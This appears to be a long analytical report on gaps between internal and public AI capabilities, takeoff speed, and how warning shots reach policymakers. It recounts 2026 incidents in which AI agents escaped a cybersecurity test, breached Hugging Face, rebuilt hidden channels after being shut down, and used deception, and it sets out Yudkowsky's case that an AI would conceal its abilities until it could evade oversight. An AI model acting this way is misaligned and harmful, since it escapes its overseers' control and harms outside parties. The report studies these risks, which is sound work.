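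Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only hacking. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separated benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | 93 days |
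| METR's time horizons (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, so the three-month figure may understate their lag. On the other hand, it may overstate China's lag, because a Chinese company can offer a model before it publishes the weights. Willison, for example, used Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service before the company had released the weights.

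With the weights, outsiders can measure a model's size, study its design, and test it without the developer's permission. Developers often publish their methods too. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot had described a technique that reached the same performance with 20% less computing power for training. But weights do not show how much data the developer used, what its whole research programme cost, or which other models it has. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included a full account of its data.

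A released model therefore sets a minimum for what its developer can do. How far the developer's internal models might be ahead depends on its release lag. Suppose that the best public Chinese model trails the best public American one by a steady $g$ months, and that the two countries' leading developers have release lags of $L_{\text{CN}}$ and $L_{\text{US}}$. The gap between their internal frontiers is then

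$$g + L_{\text{US}} - L_{\text{CN}}$$

Suppose $g$ is three months and $L_{\text{US}}$ is 2.3 months, the estimate for Anthropic in 2026. If Chinese companies release their models immediately, their internal models are 5.3 months behind. If they wait as long as Anthropic does, the gap is three months. They would have to hold models back for more than five months to have secretly caught up. That seems unlikely for companies that compete by publishing, but no Chinese developer has given an evaluator the dates needed to check this. The formula also doesn't cover a government project that releases no models.

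It is also unclear how much Chinese developers depend on American models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of industrial-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

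If the American official is right, Chinese models will tend to stay behind the American models that their developers can access, and will fall further behind the best American models if companies keep those private. If Chinese developers' own research matters more than copying, they could overtake the public American models, which would badly surprise observers who had attributed their progress to copying. Observers cannot settle this by downloading a model, because its weights don't record where its training data came from.

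Computing power is harder to hide. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. CFR likewise estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Amodei argued in 2025 that a country might hide $1 billion of spending on chips, but could hardly hide $100 billion.

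These estimates make a large secret Chinese lead less likely, but they could be wrong in the same way as the CIA's estimates of Soviet uranium. The CIA's analysts assumed that the Soviets had only the known deposits, and underestimated what the Soviets could do with poor ore. Analysts today could similarly miss smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and methods that get more out of each chip, none of which would show up in satellite images of Chinese data centres.

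## What outsiders can infer about takeoff speed

People who argue about takeoff speed often don't say whether they mean progress in the best system inside a laboratory, the best system on sale or the world economy. These could follow different paths, so "AI progress will be gradual" could be true of one and false of another.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or more. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two definitions can give different answers if capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them.

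### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He called this a slow takeoff, but a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% at the time.

Christiano's argument has two premises, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that this AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. He concludes that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed dramatically. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

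This prediction is about public economic statistics, but the argument for it starts from what developers can build. The prediction follows only if someone deploys the weaker AI widely, and early enough for its effects to appear before the stronger AI exists. Sarma and colleagues include this step in their summary of the gradual view, in which each improvement reaches users and has observable effects before the next major advance. If a developer built every intermediate system in turn but kept them all private, the growth figures might not reflect any of them.

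### Yudkowsky's abrupt one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI risk group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied point by point to Christiano's essay in September 2021 and then debated it with him. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse system would come first but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, yet earlier reactor experiments had produced hardly any power. AlphaGo also broke the trend in Go, though it added only a few new techniques to existing AI.

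Some of Yudkowsky's reasons concern the technology itself. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will improve AI for that purpose, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that few genetic changes separate chimpanzees from humans, so small changes to a design can sometimes bring very broad new abilities, whatever the designer was aiming for. A step like that in AI development would be a technical jump, and it may surprise developers' own staff as much as anyone.

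Obstacles in the outside world can also make steady progress look sudden. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. An AI that drives well still needs official permission to use the roads. Anyone with access to such a system could watch it improve steadily, but people who looked only at its economic effects would see little until it got past the obstacle.

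Yudkowsky also expects developers to hide systems that are powerful but not yet decisive, because showing them would attract unwelcome attention. In one story, which he stresses is only one possible path, DeepMind staff use an AI on a dozen internal experiments and then let it redesign itself. They give it ten times as much computing power while debating whether to alert someone outside, and decide not to. The staff see several generations of improvement that nobody outside the company sees, so part of the abruptness outsiders perceive would come from secrecy.

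Even the staff may underestimate the AI in the story, because it eventually hides its abilities from them. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, but would act once it was sure it could conceal everything. Staff would see a well-behaved system until it was too late, even if its ability to deceive had grown gradually.

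Yudkowsky expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano also expects ordinary growth for now, but only until weaker AI is already powerful and widespread. Ordinary growth figures therefore can't yet settle their disagreement. A doubling of world output in four years would be strong evidence for Christiano's view.

In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. In a further exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that in an industry as large as machine learning, a small idea rarely has a big impact without a lot of further work. This argument is a reason to doubt that one secret insight will put a laboratory far ahead, but a laboratory could still make steady progress and keep the results to itself.

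Christiano and Yudkowsky both tested their views against published results. In October, they recorded a result that Yudkowsky called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games, might refute Christiano's view of current AI outright if the reports about it were true.

Publication dates can distort outsiders' estimates of how fast AI is improving. DeepMind announced AlphaGo's October win only in late January, so outsiders saw about five months of improvement in the six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo may still have been a jump, since it was far stronger than earlier programs. But plotting its results by announcement date gives a steeper curve than plotting them by the date DeepMind achieved them.

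### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The plan assumes *approximate continuity*, meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as developers put in more computing power, research effort and data. It does not assume that capabilities will rise this way over calendar time.

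The difference matters once AI does AI research. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model from the economics of growth. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power $c$. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

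Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the last, and the first takes six months. Efficiency will be 2 times its starting value after six months, about 6 times after a year and about 68 times after eighteen months. If the company releases its latest model every six months without delay, the public will see successive gains of about twofold, threefold and twelvefold. The company's staff will see no jump on any day, and progress will stay smooth relative to the research effort that the AI systems supply.

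Nobody knows whether $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimate in several other fields was above 1, but the data were too poor to rule out a value below 1. The model probably overestimates the speed of growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, but it probably also underestimates it by holding the stock of computing power fixed.

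A delay in releasing AI systems can matter even when progress isn't explosive. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model of continuous takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. If that growth is spread evenly, it is about 2.2 percentage points a month. With a six-month release lag, the best internal system could do about 13 percentage points more of the world's work than the best public one.

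Shah and colleagues support their assumption partly with AI Impacts' finding that large jumps have historically been rare. They also argue that heavily funded fields might progress smoothly because thousands of researchers split each problem into parts. If progress requires all of the parts, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. A leap in one part also adds only a little to the total if the parts can substitute for each other.

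This explanation seems sensible, but the historical evidence fits imperfectly with Shah and colleagues' assumption that progress is smooth relative to inputs. AI Impacts measured jumps in calendar time, and only those of ten years or more. A crash programme that suddenly multiplies spending could produce a jump in calendar time but not relative to the money spent.

Shah and colleagues' evidence from AI is more relevant. One study they cite used small models to predict the average error rate across 17 tasks of a model that used 20 times as much computing power, and came within one percentage point. Another, which extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power, had errors of up to 20 points. Scores on single tasks are more erratic, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% in one step. In the two cases they describe, training compute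 increased roughly tenfold or more. They think developers can cope with sudden gains that are rare, moderate in size and limited to a narrow ability.

Google DeepMind assumes that AI capabilities will not jump sharply if computing power and research effort grow steadily, and concludes that risks should not "catch us by surprise". "Us" here means a developer, which knows how much of each went into its models. Outsiders usually know neither. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up even though its training compute was growing more slowly. This may still fit Google DeepMind's assumption if AI systems did the extra research. Outsiders would need to know how much research those systems did to check this, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. Without some measure of research effort, outsiders will find the assumption hard to refute, because a defender can attribute almost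 any jump to extra effort.

Developers don't always know more than outsiders. Shah and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages partly because users can discover abilities that the developer missed. An outsider could also find a way to make a model that is already available much more capable. The developer and the public would then be surprised at about the same time, and many people could use the new ability before anyone had tested its safety.

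### Continuous inside, discontinuous outside

In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 June 2025, calebp argues that AI companies might one day keep an intelligence explosion secret. calebp leads the grant-making organisation EA Funds but writes in a personal capacity. In the comments, calebp expects the usefulness of AI systems to be "pretty 'continuous' inside AI companies and 'discontinuous' outside". calebp argues that capabilities will accelerate while companies keep releasing models at about the same intervals, so each release will bring a bigger change. If companies also hold back their best models, outsiders will miss even more.

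There is now evidence of acceleration, at least at Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But a critic in the comments pointed out that slow, predictable acceleration might not feel discontinuous. If each release brings a slightly larger improvement than the one before, outsiders can extrapolate that too. In the growth model above, by contrast, someone who had seen a twofold gain and then a threefold one would hardly expect a twelvefold gain next.

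The intervals between releases may not stay the same. The gain at each release is the rate of progress times the interval, so a developer that improves its models twice as fast can keep the gain constant by releasing twice as often. In 2026 Anthropic announced models at or near its frontier in April, June, July, September and November. At METR's faster pace of 29 points a year, two months of progress is just under 5 points. A company on the old pace of 15 points a year would make steps of about that size by releasing every four months. More frequent releases can therefore keep gains the same size when speed doubles, but not after every further doubling, because testing a model and preparing it for customers takes weeks even when rushed.

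When the post appeared, calebp thought that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back. The public sees a jump only when a company releases such a model or some event reveals it. If the news gets out gradually, through research results, rumours and weakened versions of the model, the public may see a steep rise instead.

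Outsiders could miss an intelligence explosion even if nobody meant to hide it. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training the model. An explosion that took six months would fit entirely within an ordinary release delay of that length.

### Would a company keep it secret?

calebp considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". A company whose best models mainly speed up its own research gains less from selling them. It may worry that rivals will race harder if they learn how far ahead it is, or that a foreign state will steal the model. It may also fear that its own government will shut it down or take it over, or the government may itself demand secrecy for military reasons.

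Data centres are hard to hide because they are big enough to see from space and need huge amounts of electricity. But a company would build most of them before an intelligence explosion began, and a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs internal research. Satellite images can therefore put an upper limit on how much computing a company does, but they can't show what the computing is for. Outsiders could in principle compare a company's computing power with what its public models need, but they would have to know how heavily people use those models and how much computing power each answer takes.

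Money is a more serious obstacle. Companies seeking billions of dollars have so far attracted investors with popular products. calebp guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, but notes that private investors have funded projects of that size, such as the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion). A company could also keep earning money from weaker models. But calebp finds any cost from $70 million to $2 trillion plausible. The comparison shows only that investors will fund large projects, and those investors knew what they were paying for. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe important risks to buyers. Anthropic told prospective investors in its autumn 2026 filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for faster AI research, so raising money made the company more open.

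Employees may also talk, and bigger news gives them stronger reasons to do so. calebp replies that fewer people would need to know if AI systems did most of the research, and that the public might dismiss a warning as hype. A commenter thought that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or records of the model doing research on its own, and calebp became somewhat more optimistic that a whistleblower could be believed. The Axios report of November 2026 supports parts of both arguments, because news of the unreleased models did leak, but without a score that outsiders could compare with a trend.

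The critic in the comments doubted that secrecy would be worthwhile when rivals are close behind. If cheaper models can do much of the same work, a small lead is less valuable, and companies have so far mostly chosen to build in public. calebp answered that perhaps three companies might attempt an intelligence explosion at once, and that competition hadn't stopped them from investing heavily. This addresses the doubt about investment better than the one about secrecy, because a company that hides its best model risks losing customers to a rival that sells one almost as good. The pressure to release would ease if one company got far ahead. But the critic also noted that if only one or two companies could manage an explosion, governments would know which ones to watch.

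Foreign intelligence agencies might find out about secret AI progress, which would weaken the military reason for secrecy. That wouldn't necessarily inform the public. Soviet spies knew about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from most Americans.

AI companies seem unlikely to keep their progress completely secret for years while they depend on customers and investors. Keeping part of it secret for a few months is much easier, and companies have done so several times. If progress is fast, a few months may be enough to produce a large apparent discontinuity.

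### How much one surprising release shows

Suppose an observer sees a model score six months ahead of the public trend and wants to know whether a technical jump has happened. To use invented numbers, the observer's estimate before the release was a 10% chance of a jump and, if there was no jump, a 20% chance that the developer had shortened its release lag. A release this far ahead of trend has an 80% chance of appearing if there was a jump, 50% if only the lag got shorter, and 5% if neither happened, for example because of a fault in the benchmark.

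The observer multiplies each explanation's earlier probability by the chance that it would produce such a release, then divides by the total:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such a release | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical jump | 10% | 80% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Shorter lag only | 18% | 50% | 9.0% | 44% |
| Neither | 72% | 5% | 3.6% | 17% |

The release makes a jump almost four times as likely as before, but a shorter lag is still slightly more likely. Someone who forgot that lags can change would put all of the 90% without a jump in the bottom row, and conclude that

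$$P(\text{jump} \mid \text{release}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

This person treats the release as 16 times as likely with a jump as without one. Accounting for the possible change in lag reduces that ratio to 5.7.

The most useful further evidence would be the dates when the company's staff began using its models. If they show that the lag did not change, the probability of a jump returns to 64%. If they show that it got shorter, the probability falls to about 15%, assuming a jump would have been just as visible either way. A developer could publish these dates without revealing how it trains its models.

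If the release's lead is longer than the old lag, a shorter lag can't explain the whole lead, so the 50% in the table should be much lower.

The example leaves out gradual acceleration, which the observer should also consider. Suppose 10 percentage points of the 72% prior in the bottom row went to gradual acceleration, and it had the same 50% chance of producing such a release. The probability of a jump would then fall from 39% to 32%.

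### What a smooth public curve shows

The same reasoning applies when nothing surprising happens. If the developer releases every model promptly, a release less than six months ahead of trend is fairly good evidence against a jump, lowering its probability from 10% to about 2.5%. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would withhold a model that made a jump and release ordinary models in the meantime, the probability of a jump falls only to about 7%. If the chance of withholding is 75%, the probability of a jump falls to just over 9%, and the observer learns almost nothing.

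Smooth public progress is weak evidence of smooth internal progress when developers are likely to hold back their most surprising models. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos Preview in April 2026, people outside the company and its partners would have seen only Claude Opus 4.7, which fit the existing trend.

Years of regular releases are only weak evidence of gradual progress unless we also know that companies release their best models, and not every startling release is evidence of sudden progress.

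### Whether the difference matters to those who must respond

A minister or a security team can act only on what they see. If a model that can break into their systems appears without warning, they have to respond immediately, whether its developer built it last week or last year. The cause of the surprise hardly matters for that response, but it matters more for preparation because it determines what would have given them more time.

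Suppose a government needs six months to prepare for a dangerous ability, and starts preparing when it learns that a model has reached a warning level. The developer's models improve steadily and take nine months to get from the warning level to the dangerous one. If the government learns of each model four months late, it has five months left, which is one too few. If the developer reports its models privately as soon as staff begin to use them, the government has all nine. But if a single training run takes the developer from below the warning level to the dangerous one, even prompt reporting gives the government no time to prepare. It would have to prepare based on forecasts, or persuade the developer to wait before using the model.

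The delay matters in this example only if the danger begins inside the company, for instance because someone could steal the model or its developer could lose control of it. If the danger begins when the model is released to the public, the delay postpones the warning and the danger equally, so the government has nine months with or without the delay.

The cause of an apparent jump also affects what to expect next. If a developer has cut its release lag to three months and its internal pace stays steady, further cuts can reveal at most three more months of progress. Faster internal progress has no such limit, so a government that mistook it for a shorter lag would prepare for too little further progress.

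Officials can also try to learn more about what happens inside the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which developments would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test released models on long software projects, but only the companies can measure how much of their research AI does. Companies may not want to share that figure if their rivals don't, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that a trusted consortium could pass such data to regulators or independent evaluators.

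## Why warning shots depend on who can see them

Officials who cannot see inside AI laboratories may still hope that a warning shot will alert them in time. An AI system might, for example, deceive its operators or break into a company but do only limited damage.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. He started from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

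Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so each stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false.

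He expects no equivalent for AGI, because people can always argue about what an AI achievement means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. A sceptic can say the same about any later achievement. Experts may not help either, because even those closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Most other people knew less than Fermi and would have learned even later that it was possible.

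AI has since passed several milestones that people once proposed as alarms. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but people had made no such agreement.

The same explainer distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for warning shots. A company that has just lost data to an AI system can want better safeguards without having a view on when AGI will arrive, and a regulator with legal powers can act without everyone's agreement. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so governments could practise responding to a sign they had chosen in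 advance.

Besides fearing embarrassment, people may reasonably want stronger evidence before halting AI development than before leaving a building, because leaving takes ten minutes and a halt could cost many billions of dollars.

### Five steps from event to action

A warning shot has to go through five steps. The event happens, someone detects it, someone discloses it to people who could respond, those people believe it, and they act. Once the event has happened, the chance that it leads to action is

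$$P = p_{\text{detected}} \times p_{\text{disclosed}} \times p_{\text{believed}} \times p_{\text{acted on}}$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. To take invented numbers, if each of the four is 70%, then $P = 0.7^4$, or 24%. Most single events would fail as warnings even though every step usually works. If five such events happen independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.76^5$, or 75%.

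If companies become more secretive and the chance of disclosure falls to 20%, a single event has a 7% chance of succeeding as a warning, and five events have a 30% chance of producing at least one success. Raising that chance back to 75% would take about 20 events, and each additional event might do serious harm.

The weakest step offers the most room for improvement. Raising disclosure from 20% to 70% would make each event 3.5 times as likely to succeed as a warning, while perfect detection would make it only 1.4 times as likely.

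Real events are not independent. If all five happen at one company, its policy might be to disclose everything or nothing. If the chance that it discloses everything is 70%, the chance of at least one success falls from 75% to 61%. If the chance of disclosure is 20%, the chance of at least one success falls from 30% to 18%. Dependence can also help, because people who have seen one well-documented accident may believe the next report more readily.

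A technical jump would reduce the number of warning shots. If AI systems went from harmless to very dangerous in one step, the world might get one warning instead of five, or none. Secrecy could have a similar effect even if AI improved smoothly, because failures would happen but outsiders would not hear about them.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested these steps. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used malicious code and deception against a real software project.

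| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 2026, with earlier signs from May | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI slowed its most advanced training; METR investigated; California sued in November |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The first by 30 July, the last by 9 September | Anthropic, between 30 July and 9 September | Anthropic published an assessment in September and judged the behaviour misaligned |
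| The UK institute's test | July 2026 | The institute, in October | The institute replayed the test on newer models; Anthropic published its own assessment |

The table can't show how often companies disclose incidents, because it leaves out any incident that nobody disclosed.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Hugging Face said on 16 July that AI agents had breached its systems but that it did not know which model they used. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

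OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk by the company. In May, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal system that OpenAI had not intended for that use. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, repaired the flaw and reported it to the software's maker, but within four days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI's staff did not realise that their own models had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack.

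Even the company with the most access therefore partly failed to detect the incident. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected it, but the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Other companies may have the same weakness. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies often had not deployed safeguards internally.

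Some of the agents also attacked OpenAI's own computers that month. If they had attacked only those, there would have been no outside victim to report it, and the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to do so. OpenAI described the earlier events in its talk on 5 August, almost three months after the first of them, and published a full account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August.

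The attack also gave outsiders an accidental look at OpenAI's internal frontier, without the usual release lag. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that it called "even more capable".

It was less clear what to believe about the attack. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that people were asking the company for more details and that the FBI had declined to comment. Early accounts said the models wanted to steal the test's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, later concluded that the models' main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. According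 to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the investigators had so much evidence to read that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) discussed both companies' incidents together in *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September. The timing suggests that the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led other companies to check their records or made it easier for them to admit what they found.

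A government body ran the UK test, so at least part of one government presumably knew about the incident well before the public, which learned of it about three months later. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that in replays of the test, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. It is therefore unclear how much better they would behave in real use.

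### What people did about them

OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security, and in November California sued the company, alleging inadequate safeguards. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cited incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic while explaining a move to METR. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

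The US government's main response so far is voluntary. On 29 September the White House and leading AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline is 168 days after Hugging Face's announcement. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a company's models would gain about 13 points on Anthropic's index in that time, a gain that would take almost eleven months at the older pace. By early December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI but had passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

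It is hard to tell how much of this response the incidents caused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models, but the first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Some outsiders also doubt that such calls are sincere. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down". People who suspect that a company's warnings are advertising may dismiss a true one.

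### When disclosure causes the alarm

People can also become alarmed when AI abilities have not just jumped. Lockwood quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei writes that every few months the public becomes convinced either that AI has stalled or that a breakthrough has changed everything, while the underlying abilities rise smoothly. DeepSeek's R1 shocked investors in this way.

The Hugging Face attack may be another example. Outsiders learned within a few days in July about agent behaviour that had developed over about ten weeks. Four companies then disclosed break-ins within about two months. An observer who dated each incident by its announcement would conclude that AI systems had suddenly become much more dangerous in the summer. Some of these disclosures might have come close together because companies were searching their records at the same time.

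People are right to worry when they learn of a danger, even if it has existed for months. But they would be wrong to assume that it appeared on the day it was announced and to expect an equally large change in the next few months. Mills's report on unreleased models is harder to classify because recent breakthroughs had also surprised the companies' own staff.

Alarm can also lead to bad policy. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, warn of a repeat of what happened to nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned the public against it, and the resulting regulations, they say, stalled the construction of new American plants until 2013. They want governments to set rules before an accident rather than improvise them afterwards. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence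 is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

Punishing companies that disclose incidents could have the same effect. Suppose, in the earlier example, that harsh penalties raise the chance of action from 70% to 90% but lower the chance of disclosure from 70% to 40%. The chance that at least one of five events succeeds then falls from 75% to 62%. Punishing companies for hiding incidents would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to discover the hidden incidents.

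### Ways to narrow the gap

Safety tests have traditionally come before a product's release, because the main danger is to its customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is not enough for AI, because someone could steal an unreleased model, its developer's staff could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. The main proposals and rules for making unreleased models more visible help with different steps.

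| Measure | Step it helps most | What it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: 90 days of public use before a model helps to build its successor | Detection and disclosure | Failures during training and testing, and abilities that public safeguards block |
| Amodei: a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve later ones | Detection | Problems that the company finds and keeps to itself |
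| Brinton: only publicly released models may do a company's own research | Disclosure | Unreleased models that do no research |
| California's and the EU's reporting duties | Disclosure to officials | Incidents below the legal thresholds, and most details of the rest |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Detection and belief | Whatever the auditors may not publish |
| Whistleblower protection | Disclosure | Problems that no employee has noticed |

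#### Public release before internal research

Patel would let a company take as long as it needs to make a model safe before release. The public version could even refuse to do AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that. But the company could not use the model to build its successor until the public had used it for 90 days. Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. If a company's monitors can't reliably stop a user from getting help with a bioweapon, they probably can't catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model either.

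The comparison doesn't work for every risk. A model that always obeys its user is dangerous in a terrorist's hands but might be safe with a trusted researcher. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) supports the proposal but doubts that 90 days without trouble would show that a model is safe to use for AI research. A model that behaves well while answering millions of customers might still misbehave when given long, complicated tasks and access to a company's training systems.

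Patel's rule also would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were in training and testing. It would mostly help the public see what the best models can do. Safeguards would limit that too, as those on Claude Fable 5 hide its hacking skills. *Model access for third parties* treats safeguards as one of five ways outsiders can lose access to the best models, but it expects bigger problems from companies refusing to release models and from delays before release.

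Delaying release can also be useful. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms get early access and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. A rule that hurries companies to release would shorten that period. But Willison thinks the Hugging Face attack shows how much unequal access to models already hurts defenders.

Without a rule, companies may have less and less reason to release their best models. Patel cites a leaked investor letter estimating that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. According to the letter, more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

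Brinton, who estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at about 5 points, proposes a simpler rule that companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Without Patel's 90-day wait, this rule would slow companies less, but it would also give the public less time to find problems before a model started work on its successor. Willison (2026) quotes a related suggestion from Jeremy Howard, who argued in June that if a company wants AI to slow down and has the best model, it should prevent its own staff from using that model for frontier research. Howard would rather open up AI research than slow it.

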